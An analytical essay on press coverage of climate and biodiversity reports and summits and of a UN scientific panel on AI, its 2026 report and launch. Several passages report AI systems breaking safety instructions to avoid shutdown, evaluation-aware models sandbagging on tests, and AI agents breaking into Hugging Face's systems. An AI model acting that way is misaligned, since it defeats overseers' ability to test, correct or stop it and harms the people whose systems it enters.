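### The same event in different countries

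Worldwide averages hide large national differences, which are often easier to explain by domestic politics than by the event. From October to November 2025, coverage rose 48% in Latin America, where the summit took place, 43% in Oceania, 25% in the European Union and 18% in Asia, but fell 9% in Africa and 42% in the Middle East. In Oceania, the Australian press may have been interested because Australia was due to lead the negotiations at the next summit.

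North American coverage rose 9%, even though the five leading US newspapers had one of their quietest months. MeCCO's North American group consists of those five newspapers and three Canadian ones, so the increase must have come from the Canadian papers. Canadians were then arguing over a deal for a new oil pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific coast, so some of the increase may have been due to the pipeline rather than the Belém summit.

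The response to the IPCC report of August 2021 was equally uneven. Coverage rose by 52% in Denmark, 39% in Australia and 32% in the United Kingdom, hardly changed in US newspapers, and fell by 27% in Germany and 62% in Russia. The fall in Germany is surprising because the earlier regression found an effect of IPCC reports only there. German coverage probably fell because it had been unusually high in July, when floods killed at least 220 people in Germany and Belgium and news reports connected them with climate change.

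Some countries also pay more attention to climate change throughout the year. In the 27-country study, it appeared in 1.4% of articles in Australia but only roughly 0.25% to 0.33% in Israel, Mexico, Brunei and India. Countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol averaged 0.91%, compared with 0.62% for the rest, perhaps because the targets caused domestic disputes. Climate Matters' blog post on the ten-country study, *Comparing Coverage of Climate Change Across the Global North and South*, reports that richer countries also cover the subject far more often, while countries such as India and Thailand focus more on how it affects people.

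Wealth may not be the direct cause. *Media coverage of climate change* (2017) compared 2008 coverage in 113 newspapers across 41 countries and linked higher coverage to the quality of national regulation rather than to income. Data from one year can't show whether better regulation leads to more coverage.

### Protests, storms and the problem of cause

When coverage repeatedly rises in the months of climate summits, in many countries, the summits are very likely part of the reason. Governments set the dates long in advance, so a burst of coverage can't determine them.

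It is harder to say how much of the coverage the summits caused, because summit months contain other news. In November 2025, typhoons struck the Philippines, and floods and landslides killed more than 1,400 people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand. Many reports on these disasters mentioned climate change. They would have appeared without a summit, so the 23% rise probably overstates the Belém summit's contribution. In 2009, the Copenhagen summit opened shortly after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. MeCCO's figure for that December, which was still the record in October 2021, includes coverage of both the summit and the emails.

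Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* reports that much of the world's coverage of the Belém summit over its middle weekend focused on a protest march through the city. The protesters were there because of the summit, so the attention they drew is part of the summit's effect. But it also depended on the protesters deciding to come, the authorities letting them march, and many reporters already being in the city. A scheduled UN meeting without protesters would not get this share of the coverage.

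A summit can also be large because the public was already paying attention. Heads of government are more likely to attend when people already care about the subject and expect an agreement, and their presence attracts more reporters. Comparing Copenhagen with a quieter summit therefore doesn't show how much attention Copenhagen would have brought to a subject that few people cared about. Regression can control for things researchers measure every month, such as temperature, but public expectations are difficult to measure across countries and decades.

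The main difficulty in measuring how much attention IPCC reports bring is that there have been few releases. Another is that the August 2021 report appeared during a summer of fires and floods. MeCCO found that stories about weather and ecology dominated climate coverage that month, while the report accounted for most of the smaller category of climate science coverage. The disasters may have helped the report by making it seem urgent, or they may have taken space that editors would otherwise have given it.

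Evidence from US television suggests that coverage of extreme weather and coverage of the IPCC report stayed largely separate. Media Matters, a campaigning media watchdog, counted 95 television news segments about extreme weather from 11 to 18 August 2021. Over 30% mentioned climate change, but only 12 segments mentioned the new IPCC report. The count covers one country's television during one week and does not measure segments devoted to the report itself. Still, most of the segments left out the report even though the disasters gave journalists an obvious reason to cite it.

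### Does the public notice?

Schmidt and colleagues cite studies that found the amount of climate coverage affected public awareness and knowledge, and others that found it influenced parliaments and governments. Those studies are about coverage in general, so they don't show whether a short burst around a UN event has the same effect.

One British poll appears to show a large effect. Carbon Brief's *Concern over climate crisis at highest level in 30 years* summarises an Ipsos Mori survey from August 2021, in which nearly a third of people named climate and the environment as a big issue for the country. The share had risen 16 percentage points since July, roughly doubling. The interviews took place around the time of the IPCC release, and British newspapers also increased their climate coverage that month.

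The poll can't separate the effect of the report from the effects of the fires in Greece and Turkey, the recent floods in Germany or the approaching summit in Glasgow. It also didn't establish whether the people who had become concerned had heard of the IPCC. A better test would be to interview the same people before and after an event and ask what news they had seen.

*The appeasement effect of a United Nations climate summit on the German public* (Brüggemann et al., 2017) surveyed the same group of Germans before, during and after the 2015 Paris summit. They learned a few basic facts about the conference, and their trust in global climate policy rose slightly. But they became less supportive of Germany taking a leading role, and were no more likely to take action themselves. The researchers described the effect as modestly reassuring rather than mobilising.

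Even this design can't rule out other causes, such as the terrorist attacks in Paris two weeks before the summit, because it had no similar group of people who hadn't heard about the summit. Paris was also unusually successful, and a summit that collapsed might have alarmed people instead. Still, the result raises the possibility that news of governments meeting about a danger gives people the impression that somebody is taking care of it, an effect that counting articles can't detect.

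## Why do the UN's biodiversity reports and summits get less coverage?

Climate reports and summits may get coverage only because the public already cares about climate change. Governments have built similar institutions for biodiversity, the variety of life on Earth, but newspapers write far less about it than about climate change. A scientific body and a regular conference are therefore not enough to secure coverage.

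The scientific body is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, 24 years after the IPCC and partly on the same model. It reviews existing research and publishes at irregular intervals. For example, it adopted five reports in March 2018 and one in May 2019, and planned to launch two more within four days in July 2022.

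The conferences belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which dates from the same 1992 meeting in Rio de Janeiro as the climate convention. They normally take place every two years. Recent ones were in Montreal in 2022, Cali in 2024 and Yerevan in October 2026. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* lists the next one as Ecuador in 2028.

### Twelve newspapers over 26 years

In *Our House Is Burning*, Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues (2018) compared press coverage of climate change and biodiversity with the amount of research on each. They searched 12 major US, Canadian and UK newspapers from 1991 to 2016. Their search terms were "climate change", "global warming" and "IPCC" for climate change, and "biodiversity", "ecosystem services", "endangered species" and "IPBES" for biodiversity. They removed articles that turned up in both searches.

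Before 2000, climate change and biodiversity got about the same coverage. Climate change then began to get more, and the gap kept growing from 2003. Over the whole period, climate change got 3.3 times as much coverage as biodiversity, and in 2016 it got about eight times as much. People often repeat the 2016 figure without its date. Covering Climate Now's *The Climate-Biodiversity Connection*, for instance, applies it to the entire period.

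The team concluded that differences in scientific output could not explain the gap. After 2006, the yearly number of climate papers rose by about 1,725 a year, compared with 672 for biodiversity, but the gap in coverage had opened several years earlier. Climate coverage also rose along with research and funding, with correlations above 0.55 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For biodiversity the correlations were below 0.07, so coverage had practically no relationship to the growth in research. There is a similar mismatch in policy documents, where *Mapping hazards to the global food system* found little coverage of biodiversity loss for the amount of research on it.

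Legagneux and colleagues also compared peaks in coverage, which is more relevant to a UN calendar. They listed major events in advance, then used an algorithm to find peaks in the monthly coverage. For climate change, 14 of 17 peaks matched an event on the list, compared with 5 of 15 for biodiversity.

The search terms may exaggerate the gap. An article about disappearing bees can easily use none of the four biodiversity terms. An IPBES report on pollination drew 1,200 online articles in 80 countries, according to IPBES, but caused no noticeable peak in coverage in the 12 newspapers. The team got similar results with other terms, including "mass extinction" and "invasive species", so the search terms probably don't explain the whole gap.

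Internet searches show a gap too. In Mongabay's *A response to On public interest in conservation and internet data* (2019), researchers reported that climate change had about five times the search volume of biodiversity. They had suspected that interest in climate change displaces interest in biodiversity, but searches for the two rose together. This is some evidence against the idea that related problems always compete for a fixed amount of attention.

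*Public interest in biodiversity and climate change* (Tong, Lenda and colleagues, 2026) used search data from China and the United Kingdom for 2011 to 2022 and labelled the topics in ten leading news articles from each period when searches peaked. In China, the peaks coincided with government campaigns and international events. The International Day for Biological Diversity, held every 22 May, featured in Chinese news because the government promoted it, but it did not appear in the British articles. A fixed date can therefore draw attention in one country but not in another.

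International agreements and meetings came up often in the biodiversity news of both countries. But by a rough count per article, they came up no more often during peaks in coverage than in ordinary periods, so there is little sign that the conferences caused the peaks.

### One million species

The main exception came on 6 May 2019, when IPBES released a summary of its Global Assessment in Paris, warning that about one million plant and animal species were at risk of extinction. Indiana University, where one of the assessment's co-chairs worked, posted a running count of online articles that began on 22 April. The count had reached 12,821 by the morning after the release, about two thirds of the 18,893 recorded by 10 May. It rose by only 136 between 9 and 10 May.

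IPBES's own yearly totals, from Spaull (2022), in *Communication, Report Launches & Stakeholder Engagement*, show how unusual this was.

| Period | Main IPBES publication | Online articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, whole year | Five reports, adopted at one session | 6,553 |
| 22 April to 10 May 2019 | Global Assessment | 18,893 |
| 2021, whole year | Workshop report with the IPCC | Over 17,000 |

The Global Assessment drew nearly three times as many articles in under three weeks as IPBES had in all of 2018, a weekly rate more than 50 times the 2018 average. This ratio can't be compared with the 1.23 for the Belém climate summit, because the baseline here is coverage of one organisation, while the Belém figure includes every article that mentions climate change.

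The content of the reports mattered more for coverage than their number. The five reports of 2018 cost US$5 million and involved over 550 experts, according to UN Bonn's *IPBES 6th Plenary Session Adopts Five Major Assessment Reports*. The Global Assessment cost about half as much.

The episode may have raised IPBES's baseline coverage. The 2021 total was 2.6 times the 2018 total, even though there was no new global assessment in 2021. But better tracking could account for part of the increase, and more articles about IPBES do not necessarily mean more articles about biodiversity.

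It is also unclear how long coverage of the Global Assessment lasted. *Urgent biodiversity loss warnings fall flat* (Niranjan, 2019) put the count at just over 20,000 articles by 22 May. The campaign's entry for a social media prize, *1 million species at risk of extinction* (Shorty Awards), later claimed more than 33,000. If both counts used the same method, thousands of articles appeared after the spike, perhaps because the figure of one million was easy to cite. But the entry was written to win a prize and doesn't give the period it covers.

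Despite the worldwide totals, many large US news outlets did not cover the report when it came out. Public Citizen's *Major Papers Unevenly Covered UN Warning of Extinction* found that 31 of the 50 largest US newspapers printed nothing about it in its first week. The other 19 published 48 pieces, 14 of them reprints. Media Matters' *ABC, NBC, and MSNBC prime-time shows ignored landmark UN report on biodiversity* (2019) found that only three of 26 prime-time news programmes covered it on the day of release. Both organisations campaign for more coverage of such subjects, but their counts are easy to check.

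The Duchess of Sussex gave birth the day IPBES launched its assessment. Niranjan reports that news of the birth kept the assessment off the front pages of all but two British national newspapers. IPBES had planned the launch for months but could not have prevented this.

The quick drop was normal for a scientific report. CJR's *How well do we cover climate change* found that hard news about an IPCC report fell by 60% one day after its release. *Transience of public attention in conservation science* (Jarić, Correia and colleagues, 2023) describes such drops by their half-life, the time attention takes to fall to half its peak. For a list of the world's most endangered primates, the half-life of online searches was about two days. At that rate, attention after two weeks is less than 1% of its peak. Jarić and colleagues note that attention lasts longer when events unfold gradually or cause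 continuing controversy.

### Montreal, Cali and Yerevan

No biodiversity conference has a published article count as detailed as the Global Assessment's, so the evidence on their coverage is mostly opinion. During the Montreal conference, the researcher Lars Otto Naess complained in IDS's *We need to talk about COP15* that it had received nowhere near the international attention it deserved. He considered it as important as that year's climate summit.

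The Montreal conference still seems to have brought the series more attention. Governments agreed there to halt and reverse the loss of nature by 2030, with a target of protecting 30% of land and oceans. The British Ecological Society's *COP16*, about the Cali conference two years later, describes the convention as being in "relative obscurity" until Montreal. If that is right, a major agreement drew more attention to the conferences than decades of regular meetings had.

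The timing of biodiversity summits is sometimes a disadvantage too. The Yerevan conference ended on 31 October 2026, nine days before that year's climate summit began in Turkey. An editor with one environment reporter and a limited travel budget would probably have had to choose between the two.

### Which explanations also apply to AI?

Holding biodiversity summits every two years instead of annually is a weak explanation for the gap in coverage. The Belém summit added only about 2% to a year's climate coverage, so the less frequent schedule can't account for a 3.3-fold difference, let alone an eightfold one. An annual conference may help reporters get into the habit of covering a subject, an advantage AI has over biodiversity, but the annual schedule alone is unlikely to add much coverage.

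Biodiversity talks do involve conflict, so a lack of it is not a convincing explanation either. Geo News' *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026) describes two bitter weeks in Yerevan, with disputes over farming and fossil fuel subsidies and over whether China and other wealthy emerging economies should pay for conservation. Some countries also faced accusations of obstructing the approval of scientific reports. Biodiversity may instead lack a conflict that readers already know from politics at home. Legagneux and colleagues suggest that climate sceptics helped keep climate change in the news because reporters presented them as the other side of a debate, although this also confused the public. AI risk has a similar public argument, with well-known experts on both sides. The Dialogue may produce less open conflict, since governments negotiate so little there.

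The presence of political leaders probably does matter. On the day of the 2019 release, President Emmanuel Macron met the IPBES experts in Paris and announced measures to protect biodiversity, which gave Reuters and Agence France-Presse a second story. The same report from Yerevan quotes a French minister, a Swiss negotiator and several campaigners, but such people rarely attract coverage on their own. The AI Dialogue could easily have the same problem, because resolution 79/325 doesn't oblige leaders to attend. As with climate summits, though, leaders may stay away partly because public interest is low.

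A single headline number also helps attract coverage. Climate change has the 1.5 and 2°C limits, and Legagneux and colleagues argued that biodiversity had no benchmark as clear. They recommended claims such as "the million species at risk", which came from research published in 2004, about 15 years before IPBES made a similar figure famous. This is encouraging for the Panel, which also has to rely on existing research, because a number can make front pages even when specialists have known something like it for years. But AI risk has no agreed measure like the temperature limits, and catastrophes that have not happened can't be counted to provide one. A superlative isn't always enough to hold attention, either. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* found that the discovery in its title did not advance an issue-attention cycle in the news.

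The most convincing explanation is that there is less daily news to which reporters can link biodiversity reports and conferences. Floods and heatwaves give reporters regular reasons to mention climate change, but the slow disappearance of an earthworm doesn't prompt them to mention biodiversity. People care about animals. The University of Oxford's *Public is more interested in nature, but not enough to act* describes a rise in biodiversity-related searches from 2013 to 2020, driven mostly by charismatic wildlife. But the psychologist Kathryn Williams told Niranjan that people may not connect the animals they love with the word "biodiversity".

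This explanation does not apply to AI, which is in the news every day under a name everyone recognises. Reporters who cover AI products, companies and laws can cite the Panel in stories they are already writing. This helps less with the gravest risks, such as loss of human control, because much of the daily AI news is about other things.

The success of the Global Assessment also depended on preparation that the Panel will find hard to copy. Its publicity campaign began in September 2018, eight months before the release, and included an introductory guide in all six UN languages. The Panel had less than five months between the appointment of its members and its first report, and the resolution that created the Panel doesn't require translations.

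The Global Assessment also drew coverage because it was rare. It was the first report of its kind from IPBES, so reporters could present it as a landmark. According to IPBES, the first author meeting for the second assessment was planned for November 2025, more than six years after the first assessment came out. The Panel has to report every year, so its later reports will need new findings or a striking number to get the same treatment.

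## How was the Panel's first report made, and how did the press cover it?

The Panel wrote its preliminary report in a few months and published it without government approval. The IPCC, by contrast, spends years on a report, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The Panel can publish while a subject is still in the news, but governments have less reason to stand by its findings. Many of the first news stories described AI as advancing faster than science and regulation, and several took their strongest warning from the press release instead of the report.

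### From appointment to publication

The Panel's members first met in March 2026, the month after their appointment. By 1 July they had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the Panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Maria Ressa, a Co-Chair, told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the text in "about a month and a half". She added that the figures run only to May, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

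Three people from the United Nations University helped the Panel's members draft and edit the report, and nine officials from UN bodies acted as rapporteurs. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on questions of content. The report's account of the process mentions no outside review before publication, and describes the text as a foundation for wider consultation with experts.

The Panel alone decided what went into the report. Governments had no vote on the text, and each member had promised not to take instructions from any government. The Co-Chairs did meet the General Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before the release, and Yoshua Bengio recalled many questions there about the gap between countries that build AI and those that don't.

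Under the written rule, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. A sentence can therefore stay in the report even if some members disagree with it, and readers can't tell which sentences those are. At the launch, Ressa described a stricter test. She called the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested ones needed the most evidence and negotiation.

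### Compared with the IPCC

IPCC authors write a long report and send out drafts for comment. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through a short summary line by line until they agree on every sentence. The delegates accept the long report as a whole rather than line by line.

| Step | Panel's preliminary report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members | 234 for the report of August 2021 |
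| Time | Four and a half months from appointment | Five to seven years for a full cycle |
| Outside comments | Wider consultation after publication | Experts and governments comment on drafts |
| Agreement on the text | Broad consensus among the members | Governments approve the summary line by line |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Panel, which called its report preliminary and will have more time for the next one. But a yearly report can never have a schedule like the IPCC's.

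Government approval adds authority because a minister whose own delegates agreed to a sentence can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few academics. Reporters can also write that nearly every government, including oil exporters, accepts a finding. The Panel's report doesn't represent the views of the UN or any government, so reporters can't make that claim about its findings, and a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it.

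The main argument against having governments approve a report is that they bargain over the wording. At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP compared the Panel with the IPCC and asked whether describing the science was enough. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to separate science from policy. The IPCC doesn't make recommendations either, although many of its authors make them in their own names. Bengio said that he and Ressa do the same.

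The pressure towards caution remains even when governments are left out. Ressa said that 40 scientists from different backgrounds move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is a good reason to trust what it contains, but it also suggests that some members have worries that the report leaves out.

The long process also leaves more time to catch mistakes. The Panel's executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. A later chapter gives what appears to be the same finding, but says that roughly 60% of US employment was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. This slip has no bearing on AI risk, but opponents of a report look for such errors. More time doesn't prevent them all. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035,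 and the mistake made international news in early 2010.

When governments argue over a sentence in an IPCC report, reporters have a conflict to cover. The Panel's process creates no such conflict before a report's launch, but no delegation can delay the release or weaken the wording, and the Panel can respond to an event within weeks. For a subject that changes as quickly as AI, the Panel's method is probably better for getting coverage, though the IPCC's is probably better for getting governments to accept the findings.

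### What the report says about AI risk

The Panel treats AI agents as a major change for governance. These are systems that can plan and act towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. The report warns that the risk of losing control grows as people give agents more freedom to act. Current oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

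Safety tests may miss this behaviour because some models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model could deliberately perform badly on tests for dangerous abilities, whether or not a person has told it to. Developers design most of the methods for testing their own models, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The report contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment.

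The report covers computer security more than any other kind of misuse. One box on recent models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, describes how a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Firefox browser's developers made about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. They made 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for flaws. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems.

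The report is more tentative about biological weapons. It states that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but lists the extent of this danger among the questions scientists can't yet answer with confidence.

The report's main argument about policy is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The idea predates the Panel's report, which cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first-named author is Bengio.

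The report mentions catastrophe only briefly. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It then gives examples of misuse by people with little expertise and notes a lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

The report's findings fill 15 sections, eight on general themes and seven on particular domains. By a rough count, between three and seven of the 15 concern AI risk, depending on how broadly one defines it. Three are mainly about testing, controlling or securing AI, though one of those also covers environmental damage. Four more count if the definition includes other kinds of misuse and malfunction, since they deal partly with deepfakes, manipulation, images of child abuse and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves. Some of the seven also contain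 much unrelated material. The section on culture and child safety, for example, has a box about machine translation turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

The other eight sections cover topics such as jobs, education, farming and who owns the computers, although two of them also discuss testing and control. Some of this is good news, such as AI helping to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

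The report's most quotable figures are that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, that top scores on a very hard test rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. These figures measure how concentrated or capable AI has become, not how dangerous it is. The report has no number comparable to the estimate that a million species are threatened with extinction, which made the IPBES assessment famous.

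### The launch

UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the report to journalists in New York on 1 July. He first discussed a change in the UN's rules on unspent money that governments had agreed the day before. The official text of his remarks, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), leaves this out. He told governments "Do not wait", and left before the questions out of respect for the Panel's independence.

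Both Co-Chairs took part by video, Ressa from Schiphol airport in Amsterdam. She offered reporters three headlines: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". Bengio stressed that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance. He said progress could stall next month or continue exponentially, and governments need policies that work in either case. This message was harder to fit into a headline, and he acknowledged the difficulty, saying "We want to hear one story".

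According to the United Nations' transcript, ten reporters asked questions. They worked for ANSA, Al Jazeera English, Canadian, South African and Kurdish broadcasters, IPS News, AFP, the *Economic Times* of India, Reuters, and Rappler, the news site Ressa runs. Five of them asked what governments or companies should do, or why the Panel made no recommendations. The Co-Chairs replied that recommending policies wasn't their job. Ressa conceded that this "may sound like a cop-out".

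Reporters wanted a demand they could put to governments, but the Co-Chairs could only refer them to the following week's Dialogue. Most of the other questions were about inequality between countries, the economy and journalism. Nobody asked how people might lose control of an AI system or what a catastrophe would look like.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page has the executive summary in all six UN languages and the full text in English and French, which makes the report easier to use outside the English-speaking press.

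### The first news stories

Coverage by thirteen outlets from several regions gives an idea of how the press presented the report in its first days. It includes only nine different stories, because five of the outlets ran the same Reuters text.

Four of those five put catastrophic risks in the headline. The Straits Times and The Express Tribune (2026) both ran *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Business Standard ran *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, and tportal ran, in Croatian, *Nekontrolirani AI potencijalno nosi katastrofalne rizike*. The fifth, from The Jerusalem Post, has the page title *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which fits neither the report nor the story. The headline above the article is about AI outpacing scientific understanding and government policy.

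Reuters supplied both an alarming version of the story and a balanced one. The balanced version was a list of details from the report, which The Standard in Hong Kong published as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

The other English-language stories with their own text were Pakistan Today's *UN panel warns AI could pose catastrophic risks* (2026), Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026), WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, and a report in the Emirati newspaper The National. In Egypt, Shorouk News published *فريق الأمم المتحدة العلمي المستقل يطلق أول تقييم عالمي لفرص الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), with a headline about the first global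 assessment of AI's opportunities and risks.

| Story | Subject of the headline and opening |
|---|---|
| Reuters, in five outlets | AI outpacing science and policy, with no guarantee against catastrophic harm |
| Reuters list, in The Standard | Large benefits and big risks |
| Pakistan Today | Catastrophic risks from fast-moving AI |
| Xinhua | Release of the report, days before the Dialogue |
| Engadget | Policymakers and governance systems falling behind |
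| WAM | Governments and safety rules falling behind |
| The National | AI outpacing science and regulation |
| dpa-AFX | "Too high" risks, then the launch and Guterres's remarks |
| Shorouk News | First global assessment of opportunities and risks |

Five of the nine stories opened with AI moving faster than science, rules or governments, which was also the Panel's central warning. None opened with farming, schools or languages, though these take up a good deal of the report. This is encouraging for attention to AI risk, but the nine stories are not a random sample. Several came from a search for "catastrophic harm", so catastrophe is probably more prominent in them than in the coverage as a whole.

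The most striking quotation in these stories comes from Bengio in the press release, not from the report. He warned that science can't currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users. At least five of the nine stories used all or part of this statement. Xinhua said it came from the release. Reuters opened with the same idea but attributed it to the panel as a whole.

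The report's wording is weaker than Bengio's. It states that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and separately that poor risk management may lead to catastrophe. Bengio, a Co-Chair, combined the two in one sentence. His summary is fair, but the 40 members agreed on the report's text, and many readers got his version instead.

Other stories also seem to have relied on publicity material. The words "too high" in the dpa-AFX headline don't appear in its story, but in the press release Ressa used them to describe the risks. Engadget quoted the Panel as writing "The report finds that", but that sentence isn't in the report and would be an odd way for the Panel to describe its own findings. Two more quotations that Engadget attributed to the Panel closely match wording in WAM's story, so both outlets probably drew on the same summary.

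This is understandable when editors want a story on a 58-page report the day it comes out, but it means a few sentences in a press release can influence coverage more than months of negotiation over the text. The two Co-Chairs also did most of the talking, and Reuters, The National, dpa-AFX and Shorouk News quoted none of the other 38 members.

Reuters was also less precise than the report. The report attributes the doubling every four to seven months to one study of certain software tasks, and what doubles is the length of the tasks. Reuters wrote that AI's "task complexity" is doubling at that rate and did not mention software.

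Measuring how much coverage the report got would take a daily count like the one Indiana University kept for the IPBES assessment, or data from a news archive such as GDELT or Media Cloud, for the weeks before and after the launch. A list of stories isn't enough to calculate a spike ratio or to tell how quickly attention faded.

On 17 September, eleven weeks after the report's release, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) cited it as background to a press conference by Guterres. This shows that the report could still be useful to journalists, though such a citation is most likely in a story about the UN's own work on AI. The article also listed "superintelligence" among the risks the Panel had identified, but the report uses that word only once, in a list of terms for AI.

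### The first thematic brief

In July, the Panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as possible subjects for its thematic briefs. The first brief, released on 21 September, instead responded to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, especially more capable ones. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings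 that allow it. In his view, all three had now come together outside the laboratory. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

The Panel published an unedited advance version of the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Publishing that quickly would have been very hard if governments had needed to approve the text. The brief also benefited from coming out during the General Assembly's high-level week.

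A brief like this may be more useful than the annual report for drawing public attention to AI risk. Its whole subject is loss of control, so coverage of it is unlikely to shift to other topics, such as farming. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* and Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* all led with failing or inadequate safeguards. But the break-in was already well known, so these stories don't show how much attention the Panel added.

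The press again confused findings with recommendations. Hindustan Times wrote that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of AI, although the Panel doesn't speak for the UN and isn't supposed to make recommendations. The Panel's press release had made this confusion more likely by quoting a member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which sounds like a recommendation.

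On the same day, AFP reported a different message from Panel members at an event in New York. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". She had been asked about a former Anthropic employee who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bengio argued against shouting, since others can shout just as loudly, and called for a rational discussion that includes both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

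Ressa had described the drawback of this approach in July, when she told reporters that "careful, hedged, evidence-based warnings are quiet by nature" and lose out to louder voices. The stories from the July launch support her point, since the sentence they repeated most was one of the most alarming they could have chosen. The Straits Times reported in July that the Panel was warning of catastrophic risks, and in September that its members were warning against apocalyptic rhetoric. The two messages are compatible, because a danger can be serious without being certain, but someone who read only the headlines might think the Panel had changed its mind.

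## Could the Dialogue become a yearly news event like a climate summit?

The Panel wrote its preliminary report for the first Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Thousands of people took part, but the press mostly reported a speech from the first morning. Reporters cover a climate summit for two weeks, largely because governments have to agree on a text before it ends. Governments had no text to agree on in Geneva. They will have one for the New York meeting in 2027, but diplomats may settle it before reporters arrive.

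### Two days in Geneva

According to the UN programme, the opening ceremony began at 8.20 on Monday morning. Guterres and four other senior UN figures spoke, and the Panel then had an hour to present its report. Speeches by governments, companies and other groups lasted until lunch. In the afternoon, participants chose between a discussion of AI's opportunities and one about the gap between countries. On Tuesday there were parallel discussions of safety and human rights, a session on existing governance initiatives, more government speeches and a closing plenary.

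This order put the best-known speakers and the Panel's findings in roughly the first two hours. Tuesday's programme had nothing, such as a vote or the release of a document, to give reporters a reason to wait for the end. The discussions of safe AI and human rights also took place at the same time, so a newsroom with one reporter in the building could cover only one of them.

The United Nations' *FAQ* reports over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state and government, and more than 60 ministers. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Co-Chairs, told reporters on the first day that there were more than 4,000 participants, though that figure may include people who registered but didn't come. Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights in technology, gives 2,200 in its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).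 The UN's figure is probably the best of the three, since it dates from after the meeting and CADE gives the same number in its account of the Co-Chairs' summary.

The leaders came from small or medium-sized countries. The United Nations' *Featured Attendees* (2026) lists seven, one more than the official count, from Bulgaria, Estonia, Eswatini, Georgia, Luxembourg, Rwanda and Togo. It also lists ministers from China and Russia. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level. The US speaker was an adviser from the White House science office.

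Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the head of Google Research, Yossi Matias, were the most senior technology executives on the UN's list. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta was on it. Executives from all three companies had been invited to the G7 summit in France three weeks earlier, where leaders met industry representatives over lunch.

The neighbouring AI for Good summit had more famous names than the Dialogue. The new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting there on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. Its roughly 44 members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

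AI for Good is also much larger than the Dialogue. Its 2025 edition drew over 11,000 delegates, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, more than three times as many as the Dialogue drew a year later. A third UN meeting, the WSIS Forum on digital development, ran in Geneva from 6 to 10 July. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, covered all three in one article. A general reader probably remembers at most that the UN held a meeting about AI.

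### What the press reported

Seven stories from six outlets, dated 5 to 9 July, give an idea of the coverage. One previews the meeting, five cover the opening day and one sums it all up.

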